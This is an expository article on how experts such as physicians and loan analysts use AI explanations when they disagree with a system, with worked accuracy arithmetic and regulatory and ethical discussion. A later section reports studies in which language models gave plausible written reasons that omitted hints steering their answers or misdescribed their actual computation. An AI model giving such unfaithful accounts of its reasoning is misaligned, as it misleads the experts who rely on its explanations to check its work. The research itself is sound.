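# How domain experts use AI explanations when they disagree with a system's recommendation

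## What happens when an expert and an AI system disagree

Hospitals, banks and audit firms increasingly give their staff AI systems that propose an answer for each case, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a warning about a set of accounts. The staff still make the decision. Many of these systems show a reason for the answer, which is meant to help people know when to follow it. As early as 2004, Lacave and Díez wrote in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without explanations users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would be reluctant to accept a right one.

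Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. The physician examines him, judges his risk of getting seriously worse to be low, and plans to send him home. The hospital's AI system, which uses his vital signs, blood results and chest X-ray, rates him high risk with 82% confidence. The physician has a few minutes to work out which assessment is wrong.

The physician is a *domain expert* because she has long training and practice in the task itself, whatever she knows about AI. A *novice* has little training or practice in the task. A *recommendation* is any answer, risk score or action that a system proposes for one case, such as "high risk" here. An *explanation* is anything else on the screen, apart from the confidence score, that gives a reason for the recommendation. The physician *consults* the explanation if she opens it, reads it or looks at it,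 whatever she does next. She *switches* if she gives up her own answer and admits the man, and *overrules* the system if she sends him home anyway.

*Deference* means following the system whether or not it is right, and *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in much the same way. Switching to the system's recommendation once doesn't prove deference, because a physician may switch after checking the case and finding her own mistake.

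### What the physician might see

Her screen could show a *feature attribution*, which lists how much each input raised or lowered the output. The man's lactate level of 3.1 (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) adds 21 points to his risk score, his fast breathing adds 9, and his normal blood pressure subtracts 6. A *heat map* would colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the output, perhaps with a red patch over the lower left lung. A *similar-case explanation* would show her five earlier patients with comparable X-rays and blood results, four of whom ended up in intensive care. A *written explanation* would give reasons in ordinary sentences, for example that the raised lactate and fast breathing point to early sepsis even though his blood pressure is still normal. Today a language model usually generates this text.

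These explanations give her different things to test. If she knows that the blood sample stood for an hour before it reached the laboratory, which can raise the lactate reading, she can see from the attribution that the score relies on a doubtful number. Red on the metal marker at the edge of the X-ray would also be a reason for suspicion, but red on the lung shows her only where to look, not what is wrong there. The earlier patients help if they resemble this man in medically important ways. Written explanations are the easiest to read, but a language model can write a plausible one for a wrong answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the system had mistaken a harmless mole for melanoma, and the written explanation matched the mole's irregularities to the textbook signs of melanoma.

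One experiment directly compared several kinds of AI explanation, which few studies have done. In it, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only the AI system's recommendation and its confidence score, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or reasons generated by a language model.

The timing of an explanation also matters. All the examples so far are *feedback explanations*, which explain a recommendation the system has already given. A *feedforward explanation* is general guidance shown earlier, while the physician is entering or reviewing the case. For example, she might see a note beside the lactate field that a raised value can signal danger even when blood pressure is normal. The note may change her first judgement and so prevent the disagreement, but it cannot explain why the system rated this particular man high risk. MYCIN, a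 1970s program for diagnosing and treating infections, offered explanations at both moments. According to Lacave and Díez, a user could type "why" when the program asked for information to see the rule behind the question, or "how" after a conclusion to see the rules that had led to it.

### A worked example

How much can any of this improve the decisions? Say the physician is right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%. There are two possible answers, high risk and low risk. Assume too that their errors are independent, so that a case that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other (in practice experts and systems share some errors). Multiplying the probabilities gives four groups:

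- both are right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9);
- only the system is right in 18% (0.2 × 0.9);
- only the physician is right in 8% (0.8 × 0.1);
- both are wrong in 2% (0.2 × 0.1).

The physician and the system disagree in 26% of cases (18% + 8%), and the system is right in 69% of those (18 of 26). If the physician keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it, an explanation can affect her final answer only in the 26% of cases where they disagree.

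What it does there comes down to two numbers. Let s1 be the rate at which she switches when the system is right, and s0 the rate at which she switches when it is wrong. A good outcome is either a switch to a right recommendation or a refusal to switch to a wrong one, so

accuracy within disagreements = 0.69 × s1 + 0.31 × (1 − s0).

Overall accuracy is 0.72 plus 0.26 times that figure. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of this formula.

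| What the physician does in a disagreement | s1 | s0 | Right within disagreements | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 31% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 85% |
| Switches nearly always | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65% | 89% |
| Always switches | 1 | 1 | 69% | 90% |
| Resists every wrong recommendation, accepts half the right ones | 0.5 | 0 | 65% | 89% |
| Switches mostly when the system is right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 81% | 93% |

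When the physician settles disagreements with the system by coin toss, overall accuracy is 85%. If an explanation persuades her to accept 90% of the recommendations she disagrees with, whether they are right or wrong, accuracy rises to 89%. A hospital that ran this trial would report a gain of four percentage points, and patients would benefit. But the gain comes from her deferring more often to a system that is more accurate than she is on average, not from checking its recommendations. Whenever she accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate s, overall accuracy is 0.80 + 0.10 × s. This can't exceed the system's own 90%, which it reaches only when she always follows the system and the hospital no longer needs her judgement.

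An explanation that helps her tell correct recommendations from wrong ones can make her more accurate than the system. Suppose that when she initially disagrees, she accepts 90% of correct recommendations (s1 = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (s0 = 0.4). Overall accuracy reaches 93% even though she still accepts many wrong recommendations. She does better than the system because she overrules it correctly in 4.8% of all cases and incorrectly in 1.8%. The limit is 98%, since in the last 2% she and the system make the same mistake and she has no disagreement to alert her to it.

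Persuasion also improves overall accuracy only when the system is more accurate than the physician. If the accuracies are reversed, so that the physician is right in 90% of cases and the system in 80%, the same persuasive explanation lowers overall accuracy from 85% to 81%.

Higher accuracy alone does not show that an explanation helped anyone check the system's recommendations. Two physicians in the table both reach 89%, but one accepts nearly everything, while the other never accepts a wrong recommendation but makes no use of half of the right ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, illustrate this with two hypothetical explanations for a system that is right 70% of the time. People who follow half of its recommendations at random are right in 50% of cases. With one explanation, they follow only 30% of recommendations, all of them correct.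 With the other, they follow 90%, and the 10% they overrule are all correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

### Measuring s1 and s0

Studies should report how often people switch to the system's recommendation when it is right (s1) and when it is wrong (s0). An explanation that helps people check the recommendation should raise s1 or lower s0 without making the other rate much worse. If both rates rise, the explanation is probably just persuading people to accept the recommendation.

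Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed this pair of measures under other names: their "relative AI reliance" is s1, and their "relative self-reliance" is 1 − s0. They tested the measures on 199 crowd workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a recommendation. For half of them, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the system, which is feature attribution applied to text. With the highlighting, s1 rose from 0.30 to 0.39, a difference that only just reached statistical significance, while s0 went from 0.28 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The highlighting seems to have helped people modestly in accepting good advice. Without it, they switched to wrong recommendations almost as often as to right ones. Final accuracy was 54% in one group and 56% in the other, so measuring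 accuracy alone would have revealed little difference between them.

The method requires the person to answer before seeing the recommendation. Otherwise, when a physician and the system agree, researchers cannot tell whether the physician followed the recommendation or would have given the same answer anyway. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, likewise define reliance only over cases where the person and the system differ. They also score decisions by their payoff rather than by accuracy alone, which would count all errors equally. This matters in medicine, where a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than an unnecessary night in hospital.

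Schoeffer and colleagues object that people asked for a first answer may cling to it, and that in much real work nobody commits to an answer before the system's output appears. Both points seem right, and they are reasons to be cautious about applying s1 and s0 outside an experiment, such as in a busy ward. But the alternative measures lose the distinction that matters most here.

The gap between the rates can mislead slightly, because when someone becomes more willing to switch in general, the two rates don't change by exactly the same amount. Berger and colleagues therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. Discrimination, written d′, is z(s1) − z(s0), where z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal curve. It is zero when the two rates are equal, and about 1.5 for the physician whose rates are 0.9 and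 0.4. Response bias, −½ × [z(s1) + z(s0)], measures how reluctant someone is to switch in general.

Their ten datasets range from dermatologists judging skin lesions to lay people spotting deepfake videos. People disagreed with the system in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. With these observed rates, overall accuracy in the physician's example would be 84.5%, slightly worse than settling each disagreement by coin toss, because people who switch so rarely lose most of the system's advantage.

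*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the merely persuasive case. In the study, 240 lay people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with written reasons for all three. The fuller display raised accuracy from 62% to 67%. People followed right advice more often (77% of the time, up from 68%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (65%, up from 56%). These rates are not quite s1 and s0, because participants gave no first answer and the rates include cases where they would have agreed anyway. Still, both rates rose by about nine points, and participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict. Written reasons alone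 had a milder effect. People followed right advice more often, with no detectable change in how they handled wrong advice.

Little of this evidence comes from professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of this kind and classed the participants as novices in 20 of them. The arithmetic is the same for radiologists and crowd workers, but the values of s1 and s0 may differ.

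### More than two answers

When a question has only two possible answers and the expert and the system disagree, one of them must be right. With more than two, both can be wrong, as when a physician is choosing among pneumonia, heart failure and a clot in the lung. If the physician is still right in 80% of cases and the system in 90%, but their wrong answers always differ, the 2% of cases in which both are wrong become disagreements, and disagreements rise to 28% of all cases. The system is right in 64% of these disagreements, the physician in 29%, and neither in 7%.

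Disagreements in which both the expert and the system are wrong are much more common on hard tasks. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians typed in their diagnoses using a list of 445 skin diseases, and without the system their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The system's expected accuracy was 79%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 18% of cases, and with so many possible diseases they would seldom give the same wrong diagnosis.

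When there are more than two options, an expert who switches to the system's recommendation may only be trading one wrong answer for another. A physician who does this with a diagnosis is no less accurate than before, but her patient may get a worse treatment. An expert who overrules the system when it is wrong may also still be wrong. The best outcome may be a third answer that neither started with, and an explanation could help the expert find it, for instance by drawing a physician's attention to a blood result that fits neither diagnosis. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases from their measure because they see them as a matter of collaboration more than reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues note that their own framework cannot yet distinguish right from wrong overrides when there are more than two options.

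Treatment decisions are even harder to classify as switching to the AI's recommendation or overruling it, because an expert can also modify the recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians weighed options such as fluids, diuretics and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Some adjusted the AI's recommended plan to their own style of practice, often because the plan was more aggressive than they would normally choose.

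When a question has more than two possible answers, an expert and a system can disagree and both be wrong. A study of such questions has to separate disagreements in which only the system is right, only the expert is right, or neither is, and report how often the final answer is correct in each. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason the system chose one answer rather than a particular other one, such as a clot in the lung rather than the pneumonia the physician had in mind. This form of explanation makes little difference when there are only two options.

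## The view that explanations are for settling disagreements

On one account, explanations help experts settle disagreements with a system. When a physician and the system reach different answers, at least one of them is wrong, and she reads the system's reasons to find out which. She switches to the system's answer if the reasons point to something she overlooked, and overrules it if they rest on a mistake, in which case she can say why.

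Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, complained that people had assumed since MYCIN that knowledge-based systems need to explain themselves, without a theory of why users would turn to the explanations. They based their own theory on research into learning, borrowing its distinction between feedforward and feedback. They also listed factors that might influence whether a user seeks an explanation: the user's expertise, the type of explanation and how far the user agrees with the system. They treated agreement as something for researchers to investigate, alongside the effects of explanations on learning, on people's view of the system and on their decisions.

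### When an explanation is worth the effort

Three years later, Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, reviewed studies mostly of programs that reason from stored expert knowledge. They concluded that explanations matter to users in three situations: when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they lack a specific piece of knowledge that they need to take part in solving the problem. The emergency physician meets an anomaly when the system gives a high risk rating to a man she was about to send home. A trainee might read the same explanation after the shift to learn why lactate matters. If the system requires a frailty score that the physician has never calculated, she needs an explanation of how to calculate it before she can continue.

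Disagreement is the clearest kind of anomaly, but there are others. For example, the system might agree with the physician but report only 51% confidence in a case she finds obvious.

Gregor and Benbasat argued that people will not use an explanation if it takes "too much" effort to get, which could explain why experts read explanations when they disagree with a system and ignore them otherwise. Reading takes time, so an expert has to expect some benefit from it. In the previous section's example, a physician is right in 80% of cases and a system is right in 90%. When the two agree, their shared answer is right in 72 of every 74 cases, so reading the explanation could correct at most one case in 37. When they disagree, the physician's own answer is wrong 69% of the time, so the room for improvement is about 25 times as large. The physician doesn't know these numbers, but she hardly needs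 them to see that a surprising recommendation deserves a second look more than an expected one.

The argument applies to people who read explanations to get the present case right, but someone who reads them to learn can benefit from an explanation of a recommendation she already accepts.

### Toulmin's model and a refused loan

Gregor and Benbasat also had a theory of what a good explanation contains. They took it from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had described how people justify claims in everyday argument. Suppose a bakery asks a bank for €60,000. The bank's AI system recommends refusing, but the loan analyst would have granted the loan. In Toulmin's terms, a full explanation of the refusal has these parts:

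- the claim, which is the recommendation itself: refuse the loan;
- the data, or the facts behind the claim: repayments on all its debts would take 48% of the bakery's cash flow;
- the warrant, a rule that leads from the facts to the claim: firms that would spend over 40% of their cash flow on repayments are too risky to lend to;
- the backing, which is the evidence for the rule: 14% of such firms in the bank's records defaulted within three years, against 4% of the others;
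- the rebuttal, an exception that would defeat the claim: unless the low cash flow is temporary.

Toulmin's full model also has a qualifier, such as "probably", which corresponds roughly to a confidence score.

The analyst can use these details to find where she and the system disagree. She may find that the data include a loan that the bakery paid off in March, and that without it repayments would take only 31% of cash flow. She may know that the bank's records come mostly from restaurants, which fail more often than bakeries, so the backing is weak. Or she may accept the data and the rule but remember that the bakery closed for two months of repairs and that its sales have since recovered, which is the exception in the rebuttal. In each case she overrules the system for a reason she could write in the file. But she may also find nothing wrong, realise that she had underestimated the repayments,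 and accept the system's recommendation.

Few explanations in current systems are this complete. A feature attribution would give the analyst the data with weights attached ("repayments at 48% of cash flow: 20 points towards refusal"), but she would have to supply the warrant and the backing from her own knowledge. Experienced analysts can often do this but novices often can't, which is one reason to think this view suits experts better.

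Gregor and Benbasat expected explanations that follow Toulmin's model to be more persuasive and to lead to greater trust, agreement and acceptance. They did report that well-designed explanations had improved users' performance and learning in earlier studies, but an explanation can persuade users to agree without helping them check the recommendation.

### "Why yours rather than mine?"

An expert who disagrees already has a rival answer in mind. If she asks only why the system gave its answer, she may get a list of facts she knows and accepts. She wants to know why it gave that answer rather than hers, and a contrastive explanation gives the relevant differences between the two. Philosophers call the system's answer the "fact" and hers the "foil".

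Suppose the bank has a third option, to lend if the owner personally guarantees the loan, and the analyst prefers it. The system adds up points for each option and recommends the one with the highest total.

| Input | Points for refusing | Points for lending with a guarantee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments would take 48% of cash flow | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Five overdrafts in the past year | 12 | 11 | 1 |
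| Owner's house already secures another loan | 15 | −10 | 25 |
| Total | 47 | 19 | 28 |

An ordinary feature attribution for the refusal would put the repayments first, with 20 points. The analyst already knows that the repayments are heavy, which is why she wanted a guarantee. The contrastive explanation puts the house first, because it accounts for 25 of the 28 points between the two options. She can now check one fact, whether the owner has paid off the other loan. If so, most of the case against her answer disappears.

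To produce this comparison, the system needs the analyst's own answer. Either she enters it before she sees the recommendation, or the system has to substitute another option, such as its own second choice, which may not be hers. The table only shows how the system scored the two options. A bad scoring rule would produce an equally neat table, so the analyst still has to judge whether the house should count for that much.

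### Errors that an explanation can expose

The boldest statement of the view comes from medicine, where Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argued in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that explainability can settle a disagreement between a clinician and a system, whichever is wrong. When a recommendation is far from what a clinician expected, she can check whether the factors behind it make clinical sense.

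Amann and colleagues compared AI systems with laboratory tests. Doctors know which chemical reactions produce a test result in general, but nobody can explain the result of one particular test. An AI system can both rank the inputs that matter most across all patients and show which inputs mattered for one patient. A physician who disagrees with the system about a patient needs the second kind of explanation, and they saw it as an advantage of AI systems over other diagnostic tools.

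Amann and colleagues also limit this claim, and people who repeat it should include the limit. Explanations will settle disagreements mostly when the system's error is systematic, meaning that a bias makes it err in a regular way, for example on patients unlike those in its training data. Random errors, which come from noise and recording mistakes in medical data, are much harder to identify. One of their examples of a systematic fault is a model from Mount Sinai hospital that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there but did worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for intensive-care patients. A heat map that highlighted traces of the machine instead of the lungs would reveal this fault. Amann and colleagues use the example to show how explanations help developers, who can look at many cases at once, but a radiologist could notice the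 same problem in a single image.

When the system's error is random, its explanation may show nothing odd. Suppose the man with the fever and cough has a raised lactate and fast breathing, as many patients with sepsis do, but is one of the few such patients who would recover at home. The explanation lists the same sensible factors it would list if the system were right.

How much this limit matters depends on the share of the system's errors that are systematic. The physician who accepts 90% of the recommendations she disagrees with is right in 89% of all cases. If explanations let her catch every systematic error but no random ones, and changed nothing else, her accuracy would rise to about 93% when half of the system's errors in these disagreements are systematic. It would rise to just under 90% when only a tenth are. Amann and colleagues recommend thorough validation on varied data to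 minimize bias. That is good advice, but the better a developer has validated a system, the fewer of its remaining errors an explanation is likely to expose.

They also concede that physicians will rarely have time to analyze in depth why they disagree with the system. They take this as a reason not to give physicians an output without an explanation. But a physician who is short of time might not read the explanation either.

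### The test in American law

American law relies on a similar idea. Software that helps with diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 Congress exempted software for health professionals that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information such as test results and guidelines, and it must offer recommendations to a professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

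The agency explains how it interprets these criteria in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding. Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a device. For the criterion on independent review, FDA recommends that developers tell professionals in plain language who the software is for, what inputs it uses, and how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails this criterion, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and its users have time to study the results. It fails because users cannot tell exactly which inputs it considers, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which key variables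 influenced a recommendation.

FDA's stated concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and it does not frame the test around disagreement. But reviewing the basis for a recommendation can protect a patient only if the professional sometimes finds the basis inadequate and decides differently. The test therefore depends on professionals reviewing the basis and on that review helping them judge. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to see whether their design meets the criterion, but its recommendations include no evidence that professionals overrule wrong advice more often when they have the information.

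The agency is more sceptical about urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review a recommendation independently, even with an explanation. Software for time-critical tasks, such as a program that raises an alarm for sepsis, therefore fails the test. The 2026 guidance moved this restriction from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review, but it left unclear when a decision counts as time-critical, as the law firm Covington pointed out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The emergency physician's system would presumably fail too, since she has only a few minutes, and it would count as a device anyway because it analyses an X-ray.

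The legal paper *Explainability matters* (2025) presents a model of liability that treats an explainable system as an "AI colleague". Under this model, a doctor who rejects the system's correct recommendation is liable for the wrong diagnosis, because the system's correct reasoning "should have induced them to agree". This would be fair if doctors could tell correct reasoning from incorrect, but if explanations look equally good whether or not the reasoning is correct, the rule punishes doctors for failing to be persuaded.

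### The system as a second opinion

In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, people who check skin for melanoma likened AI to a second opinion, although they differed on whether it resembled a more expert colleague, a peer or a "less expert colleague". Very experienced clinicians described turning to it in the few cases where their own judgement left them unsure, before any disagreement with the AI had arisen.

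Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a physician cannot resolve a disagreement with a system as she would with a colleague. When two physicians disagree, each should take the other's view as seriously as her own, and they resolve the matter by exchanging reasons. The physician in charge may not simply dismiss her colleague's opinion, because she has to justify the final diagnosis. She has the same burden when a system disagrees with her, but the system does not respond to her objections. Tools that identify the key features behind an output come "relatively close" to giving reasons, they write, but these features reflect correlations in the training data, and the physician has to read a medical argument into them.

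They therefore proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician may proceed if the system confirms her diagnosis but must ask another physician if it contradicts her. They compared disagreement with the system to a case in which a trusted colleague gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. In a blog post about the paper, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they also worried that a physician who sees the system's diagnosis first could work backwards and fit her own to it.

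The rule is a useful benchmark. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 90%, a second physician would review 26% of cases. If that physician is also right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the first physician and the system, overall accuracy reaches 93% without anyone reading an explanation. This estimate is generous, because physicians with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Still, an explanation meant to settle disagreements should come close to the accuracy achieved with a second physician, at lower cost.

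Kempt and Nagel's complaint that machines do not respond to reasons applies less well than it once did. A physician can now tell a language model that the blood sample stood for an hour before testing, and the model may revise its assessment. But a model that discusses a diagnosis fluently may still give reasons that had little to do with how the system reached it. The legal paper *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* also casts doubt on using after-the-fact explanations to resolve such disagreements, and calls for a structured procedure.

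Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, question whether disagreements always need settling. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. The doctor has heard the patient's fears about bleeding, which the system did not consider, and the doctor and the system may also weigh the risks of clotting and bleeding differently. Clinical guidelines allow either choice, so the disagreement does not mean that either is mistaken. Consulting a second doctor would take time and might lead to a third suggested treatment. The disagreement could instead prompt the first doctor to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners.

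The case is hypothetical, and Pozzi and colleagues give no evidence that patients do better when doctors compromise with the system. But it does limit where the view applies. In a disagreement like this one, an explanation could show that the system lacked some information or weighed a risk differently, but it could not show whether the doctor or the system was wrong if neither was.

They also object that a doctor and a system can agree and both be mistaken, a point Jongsma and Sand (2022) had already made in *Agree to disagree*, their reply to Kempt and Nagel. An expert who consults explanations only when she disagrees will never catch these shared errors.

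### The argument in premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. When an expert and a system give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.
2. The expert makes the decision, so she needs to find out who is wrong.
3. An explanation gives her the grounds for the recommendation, and her training equips her to judge them.
4. Experts consult explanations when they disagree with the system (empirical).
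5. Consulting an explanation helps them accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones (empirical).

Therefore, a system that makes recommendations to experts should explain them, above all when the expert disagrees.

Pozzi and colleagues' embolism case falls outside the argument because it has no single right answer. Kempt and Nagel deny that the explanations available to them gave a physician grounds in the full sense. Someone who holds the view can answer the first point by restricting the view to questions of fact, such as whether a mole is cancerous, and the second by asking for better explanations. But philosophical and legal analysis can't establish that experts look at explanations when they disagree with a system, or that looking helps. Both claims need observation, and either could be true without the other.

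To test whether experts consult explanations when they disagree with a system, researchers have to compare how often experts open them after disagreeing and after agreeing. *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems* (Mao and Benbasat, 2000) and a later study in an HIV clinic offer evidence on this. Explanations help much less if experts rarely open them. Suppose the physician is right 85% of the time when she settles disagreements with a coin flip, and would be right 93% of the time if she read the explanation in every disagreement, because she would then switch mostly when the system was right. If she opens it in only one disagreement out of five and flips a coin in the rest, her accuracy rises to less than 87%.

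To test whether looking at an explanation helps, researchers have to compare how often experts switch to right recommendations (s1) and to wrong ones (s0), with and without the explanation.

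## The view that explanations persuade experts without helping them check

Sceptics expect explanations to raise s1 and s0 together, so that the physician accepts more right recommendations and more wrong ones. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, is an early statement of their case in medicine. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, summarise it as arguing that common explanation methods may fail to make individual decisions transparent or to reveal bias in them, and are no substitute for rigorous validation.

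### Explanations produced after the answer

Many explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate calculation produces them after the system has given its answer. To explain the risk score of the man with the fever and cough, a program might vary his lactate, breathing rate and other values many times, record the score each time, and fit a simple formula to the results. The physician then sees the weights in the formula, which only approximates the system. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that approximation is unavoidable, because nobody would need the original model if an explanation matched it completely (quoted in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*).

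The argument does not apply to systems simple enough to read directly. For example, if a bank's system only adds up points, the list of points is the whole computation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, makes the same distinction between models that people can read and reasons supplied afterwards.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether heat maps show which parts of a chest X-ray affect a language model's answers to questions about it. They divided each X-ray into 256 squares, greyed out one square at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. A faithful heat map would be brightest on the squares that mattered most. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation between brightness and importance was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17, and on a second set of X-rays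 it was close to zero. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer with and without the X-ray 99% of the time, but still produced heat maps.

Two conventional classifiers trained on chest X-rays did pass the checks against areas that radiologists had outlined, so the failure isn't universal. But a physician can't tell by looking at a heat map whether it is reliable. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that even a heat map that covers the lesion may do so because of the image's structure or the way the software prepared the image.

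Written reasons have the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Both methods give 95, so anyone who checked the description would have found nothing wrong.

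*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of 2025 on 100 medical exam questions, requiring them to tie each reason to a quotation from the question. Blanking out the quoted words changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test on six mostly smaller or older models, in which removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23% of cases. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model diagnosed a genetic disorder, citing both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not.

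These removal tests probably overstate the gap, because removing one finding often changes nothing when several support the same answer. A physician who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough, crackles in the chest and a shadow on the X-ray would make the same diagnosis without the fever, even though the fever was one of her reasons. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less on easy questions and when the model was right. They attribute this to shortcuts, but overlapping evidence could also explain it.

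Hints make a cleaner test because the researchers know what changed the answer. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers inserted an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and when models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. The correction is fair, but if a hint is the reason an answer is wrong, a physician would still need to know about it.

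A better reply is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the system reached its recommendation. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. One researcher quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* called clinicians "black boxes too". Even Barez and colleagues grant that if a model copied a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justified it with textbook medicine, the justification might help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They warn that it could also hide systematic errors.

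The reply works if the physician is checking evidence about the patient, but an unfaithful explanation can't reliably expose a fault in the system. If the written reasons mention a raised lactate and fast breathing, she can look up both and judge whether they suggest sepsis, however the system arrived at its score. Suppose instead that she knows the blood sample stood too long and wants to find out whether the score relies on the lactate. An unfaithful attribution might give lactate two points when the system relied on it heavily, and she would wrongly conclude that the bad sample didn't matter.

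### When plausibility misleads

Suppose a man arrives with chest pain, sweating and an abnormal heart trace. The paramedic's note says "probable heart attack". A language model gives the same diagnosis and cites the three findings. In fact the man has a tear in the wall of his aorta, which can cause all three, and the blood thinners used for a heart attack could kill him. Each reason is true, and any cardiologist would accept it as a sign of a heart attack. But the explanation omits the paramedic's note, which influenced the model's answer, and the difference in blood pressure between the man's arms, which suggests a tear.

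The patient in this example is invented, but Afolabi and colleagues tested how strongly a suggestion can sway real models. They gave the models exam questions, each with a hint that presented a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. When explaining their answers, ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The effect in a hospital may be smaller, because a paramedic's guess is a weaker cue than a hint that claims to give the correct answer.

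Experts can also reject a correct recommendation because its explanation looks implausible. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a dermatologist whose system highlights part of a mole where she can find no sign of cancer. Suppose the system has detected a fine texture that is more common in melanomas but that no dermatologist has learned to recognise. She overrules the system, and a biopsy later confirms melanoma. This example is also hypothetical, but the difficulty is real, because a dermatologist cannot tell from the heat map whether the system has found an unfamiliar sign of cancer or a meaningless quirk of the photograph.

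The emergency physician disagrees with the system in 26 of 100 cases. Suppose that in those cases she finds the explanation plausible for 90% of the system's right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. A plausible explanation should then make her only slightly more confident that the recommendation is right.

| Disagreements per 100 cases | System right | System wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
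| All | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Plausible explanation | 16.2 | 6.4 | 72% |
| Implausible explanation | 1.8 | 1.6 | 53% |

A plausible explanation hardly changes the odds that the recommendation is right. An implausible one lowers them a good deal, but if she knew nothing else about the case, she would still do slightly better following the system. She would be justified in overruling it on that ground alone only if implausible explanations were more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8) as common with wrong recommendations as with right ones, and here they are only twice as common.

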